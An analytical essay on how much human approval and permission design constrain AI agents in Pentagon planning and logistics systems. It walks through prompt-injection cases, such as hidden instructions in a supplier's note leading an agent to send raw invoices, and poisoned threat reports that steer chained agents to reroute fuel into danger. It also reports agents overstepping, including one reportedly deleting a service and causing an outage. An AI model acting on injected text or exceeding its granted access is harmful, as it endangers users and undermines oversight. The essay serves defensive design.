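Military leaders often present that approval as the safeguard. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. The Pentagon's Agent Network, a project to bring agents into military planning, comes with a similar promise that commanders decide. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) notes that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that only advise, and attributes the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that such systems leave humans in control.

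Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The reviewer sees what matters to the decision.
2. The reviewer has time to consider it.
3. The reviewer can judge whether the action is right.

If all three hold, a harmful action should not get past the reviewer.

The premise that an approver can see what is wrong with a request is doubtful even for an ordinary office task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent, misled by instructions hidden in a supplier's note, builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file was built from raw invoices. Similarly, a prompt that asked the officer to approve "Add remark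 to shipment" would not show who could read the remark about the village informant.

Hossain and colleagues then had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt also showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when people could read the user's original instructions and a full log of events. A fourth group saw the same facts as the group with the log, but arranged around the consequence of approving, and still approved 24.2%. The study was small and exploratory, and the difference between the last two groups could be chance, but the improvement from giving people more information was much larger.

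Complaints from actual users fit this result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often review works.

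A reviewer may also never learn that other choices existed. A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that fast AI systems can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows that anyone has made a choice. It gives no data, but the fuel case shows how this could happen. The model searched only for depots with at least 20,000 litres to spare. If three nearby depots had 8,000 litres each, they could have covered the gap together, but the officer confirming the rail depot would never have seen them.

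Better prompts slow down approvals because they take longer to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the display of consequences, so 100 approvals a day would take 55 minutes instead of 27. But military users are adopting AI to work faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that a 20-person team using Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003.

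People also pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The experiment has limits, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk and Anthropic was promoting an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with the result, since users approved 97% of prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners also said that time and fatigue affected how closely they watched an agent.

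In the best-known military example, which is disputed, Israeli officers reportedly took as little as 20 seconds to approve each target suggested by Lavender, a system for identifying suspected fighters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says these early reports were probably wrong and attributes what happened to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed beforehand to accept. If this is right, that threshold mattered more than how quickly officers reviewed the targets.

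Reducing the number of permission prompts may not be enough to prevent a model from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action, some left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and the rest set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked about each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when asked. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive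 actions that went through in their group.

Some encouraging evidence suggests that military training helps people judge AI advice. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft from three visible features in 7 or 10 seconds. The cadets gave an answer, received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians of similar age and education. When only trials in which the AI was wrong were counted, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences in background.

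The study probably overstates how often cadets rejected correct AI advice. Its figure of 44.4% of trials would suggest that distrust is the greater danger, but the number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and no reason to switch.

A confirmation prompt is a harder test than the one the cadets faced. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they could check the advice against the picture. The logistics officer starts with fields the model has already filled in and may have no independent information about the road.

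Israeli personnel were also slow to defer to a machine. The abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 of them used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, particularly if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. In realistic simulations reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI advice had no detectable effect on people's decisions, apparently because they trusted what they could see for themselves.

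These results weaken the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests, but they don't establish that soldiers catch its mistakes. The Israeli experiments measured willingness to approve a strike, which can fall for good recommendations as well as bad ones. None of the military studies had people approve dozens of routine changes in a day, the condition under which Anthropic's testers did worst. A logistics officer confirming edits to shipment records is probably more like those testers than like someone deciding on an air strike.

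### What approval still achieves

Someone could still want a person to approve each action, because approval makes somebody responsible. An action can add the submitter's identity and the time to the record it changes, so the record would show who sent the tanker. Officers have reason to take that responsibility seriously. Lushenko (2026) argues in *AI, trust, and the war room* that leaders who followed a machine's advice into a failed war could face anything from censure to removal from command. But if the platform had withheld the report about mines, the record would name an officer who could not have known about the danger, so a fair investigation would also have to establish who set the permissions.

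Approval can also stop gross errors, such as an order to send all the brigade's fuel to the wrong country. People do better when the problem is visible in the request itself. When the consequences were displayed, volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved 7 of 40 requests of that kind, compared with 22 of 80 in which the problem depended on earlier steps. But even visible problems can get through, since most of Anthropic's testers approved plainly dangerous commands. The company's users reject 39% of its agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people examine a plan more carefully than one prompt in a long series.

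Automated checks can take over part of the work. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. When it could block actions, it cut the share of one agent's runs with harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. In testing, it missed roughly one harmful case in ten, as did Anthropic's checker. In both studies, the people who built the checker also reported the results. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

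Approving actions one at a time also doesn't limit their number. Shereshevsky argues that a traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, so an army could cause far more destruction without approving a single unlawful strike. Similarly, five officers could each take 10,000 litres of diesel from the rail depot for good reasons and leave it with nothing to spare for the engineer battalion.

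An administrator could prevent that with a submission criterion that requires each depot to keep a reserve, which would work even when officers are tired. The platform can also check that the depot is open and has enough fuel. The officer would still have to decide whether the road is safe, so the confirmation prompt would need to show the route and any threat reports the officer is cleared to read.

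## Whose authority the model acts under

So far the fuel assistant has worked under the account of the officer who asked the question. The platform could also run it under a service identity, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person and has its own permissions. The same question might then return records that the officer's own account cannot open.

### Three arrangements

When an agent runs under a user identity, the platform checks each request against that user's permissions. When it runs under a delegated grant, it acts for the user with a credential that covers only part of what the user can access. When it runs under a service identity, the platform checks the program's own permissions, regardless of who made the request.

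Suppose a driver may read records 1 to 4 of the brigade's ten, and a service account may read all ten. The agent connects through an application that an administrator has restricted to records 3 to 8. If P(x) is the set of records that x may read and A is the set the application may reach, the results for a driver's question are:

| Arrangement | Rule | Records the agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| User identity, without the application's restriction | P(driver) | 1 to 4 |
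| Delegated grant | P(driver) ∩ A | 3 and 4 |
| Service identity | P(service) ∩ A | 3 to 8 |

Only the service identity gives the agent records that the driver could not open.

A user identity and a delegated grant can look alike in daily use because the builder's choice of tools already limits what a model can query. They differ if someone tricks the agent into using a tool that the builder forgot to remove. The agent can then open records 1 and 2 with a credential that carries all the driver's permissions, but not with the delegated credential.

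### How Palantir builds them

Functions in AIP Logic use the permissions of the person who runs them by default. According to Palantir's *Execution mode settings*, builders can instead choose project-scoped execution, which gives a function the permissions of the project that contains it. Users still need the markings on everything the function uses, but Palantir lists no such requirement for row filters. An officer whose filter shows only one area's threat reports might therefore get an answer based on reports from a neighbouring area. Project-scoped execution may not work with row-filtered data at all. In the forum post *AIP Logic can't use Ontology types backed by Restricted Views*, a user reported errors after switching a function that used such data to project-scoped execution.

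Agents built outside the platform can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems find and use external data sources and tools. Palantir's *Ontology MCP (OMCP)* describes a service that makes selected object types, actions and queries from an application available as MCP tools. The brigade could use it to give a trucking company's agent access to only the shipment records and the "Mark as delayed" action. A separate product, Palantir MCP, gives developers more than 70 tools for changing the structure of the Ontology, such as by adding an object type, but it cannot edit the records. Palantir says a person must approve any structural change before it reaches the main Ontology.

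Ontology MCP can supply either a delegated grant or a service identity. It uses OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing tokens, which are temporary credentials that a program presents with its requests. Palantir's *Authentication and authorization* describes two ways to get a token:

- With an authorisation code grant, a user signs in and consents, and the token carries only that user's permissions.
- With a client credentials grant, the agent presents an ID and a secret of its own and acts as a service user.

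The restrictions on the application narrow both kinds of token.

An administrator could easily pick the wrong grant. The same page recommends client credentials for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, but Palantir's *MCP tools and agent configuration* says that Copilot Studio supports only the authorisation code grant, with a service user that helps to issue tokens on users' behalf. The choice of grant determines whether a driver's question runs with the driver's permissions or the program's.

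Palantir's newest route, a trial product called Agents, is harder to classify. Palantir's *Agents* explains that developers write these agents from templates for Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's agent software, and that the platform creates the credentials so nobody has to put a password in the code. According to Palantir's *Scoped permissions*, the credentials work "on your behalf", within limits set by the Ontology selected when the developer publishes the agent and by the restrictions on the underlying application. Neither limit depends on who later calls the agent, so its access may not narrow when a driver asks the question. *Agentic Workflows in Foundry* adds that Palantir is moving these permissions to the project that holds the agent's code. It also warns that some templates may still use a service user and advises builders to check.

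Which of these arrangements Maven's assistants use is not public.

### The confused deputy

Giving a program its own authority was dangerous before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a shared compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare's staff had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file to receive the debugging notes, the compiler used its permission to write over the records.

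The compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare but no way to specify which it was using for a given file, so Hardy calls it a confused deputy. Blocking the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people who were allowed to write there. Tymshare's programmers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

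Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could pass one for the billing file only if the user already had access to that file. A token that carries the driver's permissions works similarly but is coarser, because it covers everything the driver may do through the application instead of one file.

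An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it chooses what to open based on text from several sources. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an agent that has broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because the platform checks the agent's permissions, not the user's.

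Running the agent under the user's identity would prevent that deletion but leave another version of the problem. If a general's assistant reads a contractor's note that contains hidden instructions, the contractor gains some influence over a program with the general's permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that retrieved information may inform an agent's decision but has no right to authorise it. Models don't reliably make this distinction. Delegating access only to fuel records would at least keep the general's other files out of the agent's reach, whatever instructions the note contained.

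### A driver asks a question

Suppose the brigade runs an agent under a service identity that can read the threat reports. A driver with low clearance asks it why convoys are avoiding the port road. This case is realistic for a system with as many kinds of user as Maven. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the Pentagon has extended Maven to unclassified, secret and top-secret networks and to environments shared with allies.

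The agent should read only what the driver is permitted to read, and its own permissions should only narrow that access. If the agent reads everything and is told to leave out the secrets, only the model's choice of words keeps the report from the driver. A summary that omits the informant but mentions "a local source" still reveals that an informant exists. *Agentic Workflows in Foundry* similarly advises builders to use the user's own sign-in or an explicit on-behalf-of design where each user should see different rows, and not to treat a service identity as equivalent to every user's permissions.

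The driver's permissions should also govern the actions the agent takes. The "Reroute shipment" action requires the submitter to belong to the Logistics group. If the agent submits it under a service identity in that group, the condition is met for every driver who asks, and drivers could move the brigade's fuel even if an administrator wrote the condition correctly.

What the agent may include in an answer depends on who else will see it. In a private chat, the agent needs to check only the driver's own permissions. If an officer asks the same question in a channel that drivers can read, the agent should use only records that everyone in the channel may see, or reply to the officer privately. Standards for this are unsettled even in simpler cases. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) request public comment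 on how to work out the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user may see the combined answer.

One reasonable exception is a function that has more access than its user but can release only what a person has approved in advance. The driver needs to know that the port road is closed, even if the reason is secret. An intelligence officer could approve a function that reads the threat reports under a service identity and returns only "open" or "closed". If a language model wrote a free-form answer from the same reports, there would be no assurance that it contained only approved information.

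### An agent watches the feeds overnight

Suppose an agent monitors incoming threat reports while the staff sleep. At 02:00 a report warns of mines on the road that a tanker is due to take from the rail depot at 05:00. Nobody has asked the agent a question, so there is no user whose permissions could apply.

Palantir's automations normally use their owner's permissions. Palantir's *Security* says that the platform checks the trigger with those permissions and carries out actions as the owner. Ownership can change by accident. Palantir's *Security and permissions* describes a version in which anyone who edits and saves an automation becomes its owner, after a warning. For example, a colonel who corrected a spelling mistake in an automation that runs an agent overnight would give the agent a colonel's permissions. More recent Palantir documentation says that the editor may have the option to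 become the owner.

A service identity is the better choice here because it can own an automation independently of any person. Palantir's *Third-party application ownership* notes that the automation then keeps running when people leave or are away. The brigade should let the service identity read only the threat reports, roads and shipments it needs to watch. These choices matter more as agents become more common, since Palantir recommends using automations to start its new Agents.

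The service identity should also have much less power to act than to read. It might place a temporary hold on a tanker that hasn't left, which an officer can lift in a minute. Rerouting the tanker should require the duty officer's approval, and that approval should count only if the officer could have submitted the action personally. Otherwise, an officer without the authority to reroute a tanker could do so by approving the agent's request. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

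Each recipient's permissions should govern the alert, as they already do for Palantir's notifications, so an intelligence officer might receive the full warning while the tanker's driver received nothing. Withholding the warning protects the informant but could get the driver killed. Someone therefore has to prepare a second message that drivers are allowed to read, such as "Rail road closed, await orders", before the brigade needs it.

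### What the audit record should contain

An audit record for either case has to separate the person or event that started the work from the program that carried it out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends evidence that connects the initiator to the running agent, the task, the action and its effect. Applied to the brigade, that might look like this:

| Entry | Driver's question | Overnight alert |
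|---|---|---|
| Started by | The driver | The new threat report that triggered the automation |
| Carried out by | The agent and its version | The agent and its version, under its service identity |
| Permissions applied | The driver's, narrowed by the agent's grant | The service identity's |
| People responsible | The driver for the request, the agent's owner for its settings | The agent's owner, and the duty officer for any change they approved |
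| Result | Records read and answer given | Records read, alerts sent or withheld, and changes made |

If the overnight automation ran as the colonel, the record could suggest that the colonel held a tanker at 02:00, while asleep. Investigators could not tell which of the brigade's drivers had asked about the road if the driver's agent ran as a service user and recorded nothing else. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the log entries look legitimate, which delays detection.

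The ordinary run logs in AIP Logic would not be enough for this. According to Palantir, when a function runs with the user's permissions, the platform keeps the logs for 24 hours and shows them only to that user. In project-scoped execution, everyone with access to the project can see the logs, and a builder can store the last 10,000 runs in a dataset. The user who reported errors on Palantir's forum had wanted to switch to project-scoped execution so that colleagues could see the logs. A builder who wants better records may therefore prefer this mode, even though functions no longer run with each user's permissions.

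### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice is a document from the Australian Signals Directorate. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, released it on 1 May with partners from all five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and the US National Security Agency is a co-author. Under the guidance, each agent should be a distinct principal, meaning an identifiable party with its own cryptographic keys. Organisations should keep a register of their agents, refuse access to any agent not on it, issue credentials that expire when the job ends, and check permissions at every request.

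The same document advises using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that would exclude much of what armed forces want agents to do. For example, the Pentagon plans to deploy the first targeting agents from its Agent Network within a year of launching it, according to its AI office, the CDAO (since renamed). The guidance is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry in general, and has no separate rules for military operations.

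The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage and has not yet produced its planned practical guide. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to link an agent's identity to the person who approved its action. The paper does not cover plain retrieval systems. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and is taking feedback on a rolling basis, according to the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the page's term for AI).

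American intelligence agencies are also still building the means of identifying agents that the guidance assumes. Their chief information officer, Douglas Cossa, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system for this across agencies, and announced pilots for the autumn. In Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026), Cossa contrasts the older policy of granting as little access as possible with the new habit of giving an agent everything it needs to work independently.

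### Whether an agent needs an identity of its own

Some products avoid the issue by running agents under a person's identity. Alation, which sells data catalogues, describes an agent service in its *Security Overview* that runs every request as the person who made it. This means the agent can't open anything its user couldn't, and the administrator has no second set of permissions to maintain. But the identity changes at one point, when the service switches to a stored credential to reach the data warehouse.

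In *Back to the Future*, NIST staff want agents to have their own identities. They object to people giving agents their passwords or letting agents run under their local accounts, because nobody can then prove whether the person or the agent acted. This is a strong objection to sharing passwords, but a weaker one to a platform that runs the model inside the user's session, since the platform could record which requests came from the model without giving it a separate account.

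The opposite worry is that an agent with its own identity will also collect its own permissions, since every new data source is a reason to add one. If the agent uses all of them to answer every user, it can do things for a user that the user isn't permitted to do, as Hardy's compiler did. But an agent can have its own name in the log while the user's permissions limit what it may do. NIST wants an agent's credentials bound to the user or system operating it. OpenAI proposes a token for each task, tied to both the agent and whoever started the work. The agent would exchange this token for narrower, short-lived credentials.

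That combination works better for the driver's question than either approach alone. It takes more work to build than borrowing an identity, but it lets an administrator disable a faulty agent without locking out the driver. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid and that cancelling a token may not stop work already under way, so disabling the agent takes both steps. Borrowing an identity doesn't work for the overnight alert, because the only person whose identity the agent could use is asleep.

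Somebody still has to choose how narrow each grant should be. Zhou and Zhang describe cryptographic credentials that one agent can pass to another without widening the permissions, but in some of the systems they survey, a model selects the initial scope by matching permissions to the wording of the task. For the officer's question about diesel, the model might plausibly grant access to shipments, depots and units but leave out the report about mines, even if the officer is cleared to read it.

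## Permissions in military planning pilots

In at least three projects, the Pentagon has had to decide how much access to give AI agents. Thunderforge helps headquarters draft and test war plans, Agent Network monitors intelligence systems for commanders, and GenAI.mil lets ordinary staff build their own agents. The detailed permissions are not public, but announcements, contractors' papers and users' complaints give some idea of what the agents can read and do.

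### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, whose main concerns are China and Russia, were to use it first, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). DIU did not disclose the contract's value (Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*).

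Scale AI is the integrator and supplies the agents. Microsoft supplies language models, and Anduril, a defence technology company, supplies its Lattice software. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) describes Lattice's role here as modelling and simulation infrastructure, but Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* describes it as a data-sharing system. The difference matters for permissions because a simulation can run on invented forces, while a data-sharing system could show an agent where real ships are.

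In its solicitation, DIU asked for software that could summarise large volumes of information, draft plans and orders, and run automated wargames to compare courses of action (alternative ways of carrying out a mission). DIU expected the two commands to use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments. An agent could do all of this without being able to send orders to units.

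Thunderforge would need to read a lot of data. Breaking Defense reports that planners of a major operation have to gather the locations of possible targets, readiness reports, transport timetables, the loads that bridges and ports can bear, and stocks of everything from ammunition to spare parts. Much of this information is in old systems that don't work together. The list describes the planners' job, and nobody has published which of these databases Thunderforge's agents can query. DIU and Scale AI told Breaking Defense that the system would handle classified information at several levels.

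More information is public about the tools. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a paper that promotes the company's military work, names SAFE-SiM as one of the first simulations that Thunderforge's agents can call. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed SAFE-SiM to model missions from the seabed to space, faster than real time. A planner types a question in ordinary language, and an agent starts a simulation, collects the results and writes a report. Other agents can then change variables and start further runs automatically.

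Permission to start a simulation is much less dangerous than permission to move fuel, since a bad run wastes only computing time. But whoever picks the variables also shapes the advice. If an agent planning a brigade's fuel supply tried a thousand combinations of depots and trucks but always assumed that the roads were safe, the results would not show the officer how unsafe roads could keep the fuel from arriving.

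Running these models used to require specialists in operations research. Scale AI presents removing them from routine runs as a benefit, because planners get answers in hours or days and the specialists can work on harder problems. It also lets many more people query the models, and the results may reveal secrets. Suppose a planner isn't cleared to know the range of a new missile. If simulated strikes succeed at 400 and 500 kilometres and fail at 600, the planner can infer the approximate range without opening a restricted file. Scale AI describes SAFE-SiM as working across several levels of security, but how it would handle a case like this is not public. The risk will grow if, as the company expects, planning agents eventually reach all of the Pentagon's hundreds of modelling tools.

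The same paper describes feeding live sensor data into plans as something future systems may do, and "not yet a capability". Thunderforge's agents were therefore probably working from stored information and simulations as of January 2026.

Both commands were still testing the system at that point. Bob Stephenson, an Indo-Pacific Command official, said that staff would use it in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy (Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that Thunderforge was in use across both commands by October 2026. It also reported that planning teams in an independent test had finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups.

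The reported 36% speedup deserves some caution because it comes from publicity for a Scale AI eBook. The same figure is in the title of a page the company sponsored, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The summary attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it. There is also no public information about what data the teams' agents could read. A team with every relevant database already connected might work much faster than one whose agents had the restricted access of an ordinary staff officer.

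### Agent Network

Thunderforge mostly helps people who are already working on a plan, while Agent Network is supposed to detect things before anyone asks. The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting" AI projects, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project, with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America (Southern Command) as partners.

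*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a release from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), names two contractors, Palantir and Lumbra. The project builds on Palantir's work on Maven. Lumbra is a smaller company that makes orchestration software, which coordinates the work of several agents. The release also credits "frontier AI companies" without identifying them.

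CSIS reports that a March 2026 memo gave the CDAO sole charge of Maven, so one office now oversees both the platform and the agents that build on it. The Pentagon renamed the office in November but left existing programmes in place (Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026)).

According to the release, the agents "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The release does not name individual feeds. Continuous scanning implies standing permission to read, like the agent that monitored the brigade's threat reports overnight had. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether the agents use a service identity or how narrow its access is.

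The release gives one explicit limit, that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This rules out an agent that picks and attacks a target with no person involved, as well as one that makes the final choice of target by itself and leaves only the attack to people.

The statement that a commander selects the target specifies almost nothing about what happens before the choice. "Select" could mean the whole process of narrowing the candidates to one, or only the last step. Suppose agents score 400 vehicles and show a commander the three with the highest scores. The commander selects the target, so the statement is true. But the agents have ruled out 397 vehicles that the commander never saw, and if the most important one was among them, the commander had no chance to choose it.

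The statement also does not cover lesser actions, so agents could be allowed to redirect a surveillance drone, change a record, draft an order or reserve a missile for a target that a commander has yet to approve without contradicting it. There is no public evidence that Agent Network's agents can do these things, but contractors are clearly considering some of them. Scale AI, which is not a named contractor on this project, is developing a separate alerting system whose agents adjust where sensors point without waiting for a person.

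The release also makes a broader promise that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". If redirecting a drone counts as a decision, a commander has to be in charge of that too. But being in charge could mean approving each step or only being able to intervene. Scale AI's paper argues for moving commanders from the first role to the second, and an official could describe either role as being in charge.

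The agents' role after a commander approves a target is equally unclear. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* reports that when the Pentagon first described Agent Network in January, it gave the scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Agents could therefore help carry out an approved strike without contradicting the June statement.

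The release promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but no results are public. Publishing the kinds of action that the agents can request, and which need approval, would be more informative. It would reveal far less to an enemy than a list of intelligence feeds.

### Agents that staff build for themselves

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service for its roughly three million personnel, has far more agents, and they have access to less sensitive data. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which builds agents from descriptions that staff write in ordinary language. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a tool for unclassified administrative work, such as drafting award submissions or breaking a project into steps.

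Staff built over 40,000 agents in the first week, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that, according to an official, the number had passed 103,000 by mid-April. The Google-sponsored page now gives a figure of more than half a million. These figures count agents created, many of which may be little more than experiments. By mid-April users had opened 1.1 million sessions, an average of about 11 per agent. A popular agent can have thousands of sessions, so most agents must have had very few.

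The service is authorised for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Within that limit, an agent can take in "various data sources", and builders can share agents with their teams, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. Its examples include turning controlled images into memos and analysing financial data. Since June 2026 the Pentagon has also been adding the data behind GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents (CDAO, 2026).

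It is unclear from the Pentagon's public descriptions whether a shared agent reads files with the permissions of the person who shared it or those of the person using it. Suppose a budget officer gives an agent a spreadsheet of salaries and then shares the agent with twenty colleagues. If the agent reads the file with the officer's permissions, all twenty could ask it what anyone earns.

In August the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal. The ChatGPT version offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that users set up for a particular task), with more features to follow (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A month later Defense One reported that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

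Many of those users may have found the service quite restricted. In September an unnamed official said that work that takes 20 minutes with the Claude subscription the official pays for at home would take four hours on government systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes three complaints: GenAI.mil has no API (an interface through which other programs could call it), the official can't build agents, and the service can't work inside an email inbox.

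The official's complaint about building agents is odd because colleagues had already built hundreds of thousands, and Vincent's article includes a photograph of a July class that taught sailors how. The official may have lacked access to Agent Designer, or may not have considered the tools it produces to be agents, since one that can't access the inbox can draft a reply but can't send it.

That is an advantage for security. Breaking Defense describes an agent at Amazon's cloud business that reportedly decided to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again, which caused a 13-hour outage because nothing required the agent to ask first. An agent that only produces text for a person to copy elsewhere can't do that. The limits that frustrate the official probably keep most mistakes on GenAI.mil small, and the agents' permissions will matter more with each limit the Pentagon removes.

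### When agents pass work to one another

An agent with few permissions can still contribute to a serious mistake if another agent acts on what it writes. Suppose the brigade divides its work between two agents so that neither can both read secret information and act on it. A watch agent reads threat reports but can't change anything, while a transport agent can reroute shipments but can't read threat reports. Then someone lets the watch agent send messages to the transport agent so that tankers can avoid danger at night.

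| | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Watch agent | Threat reports | Send a message to the transport agent |
| Transport agent | Shipments, depots and messages from the watch agent | Reroute shipments |
| The pair | Threat reports, shipments and depots | Reroute shipments because of a threat report |

Together, the two agents now have a power that no administrator gave to either one. At first this works well. When a report warns of mines on the port road, the watch agent writes "Avoid port road, informant saw mines near bridge", and the transport agent reroutes the tanker. But the transport agent also copies the message into the shipment record, so the drivers again learn about the informant, this time from an agent that could not open the report.

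Anyone who can get text into a threat report can now influence where the fuel goes. Suppose the enemy feeds an informant a false story about mines on the rail road. Every permission check passes as the watch agent accurately summarises the report and the transport agent responds, as it should, by moving the tanker to the port road, where the real mines are.

For a larger group, let R(i) be the records that agent i can read. The information that may influence an action by agent j is at most

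I(j) = R(j) ∪ ⋃ R(i), taken over every agent i whose messages can reach j, directly or through other agents.

This is an upper limit, since a message usually carries only a fraction of what its sender has read. But nobody can know in advance which fraction a language model will include. The number of routes also rises quickly as agents are added. Ten agents that can all write to one another have 90 one-way connections, and a secret could pass through several of them in turn. The Army has plans on roughly this scale. One of its cyber task forces has planned an entire protection team of agents with separate roles, such as network analyst, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

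Least privilege, the usual remedy for excessive access, does not solve this problem. Scale AI's paper describes agents that work in chains while a central coordinator assigns tasks and enforces least privilege. In the brigade, both agents already satisfy least privilege, because the watch agent needs the reports and the transport agent needs to reroute shipments. An administrator who reviewed each agent's settings separately would find nothing to remove. The coordinator would also have to check each message and decide whether to let information from that source trigger that action.

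One way to do this is to apply the marking on a threat report to anything the watch agent writes after reading it. That protects the informant, but the transport agent can't open the warning, and the tanker drives into the mines. A better arrangement, like the approved function for the driver's question, would let the watch agent send only the name of a road and the word "closed". That also leaves no room for instructions an enemy has hidden in a report, an attack that Scale AI's paper warns about.

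Restricting the message does not protect against the false story, because the transport agent would receive "Rail road, closed" even if the report was false. Rerouting should therefore need an officer's approval, as with the overnight agent, and the officer must also be cleared to read the original report.

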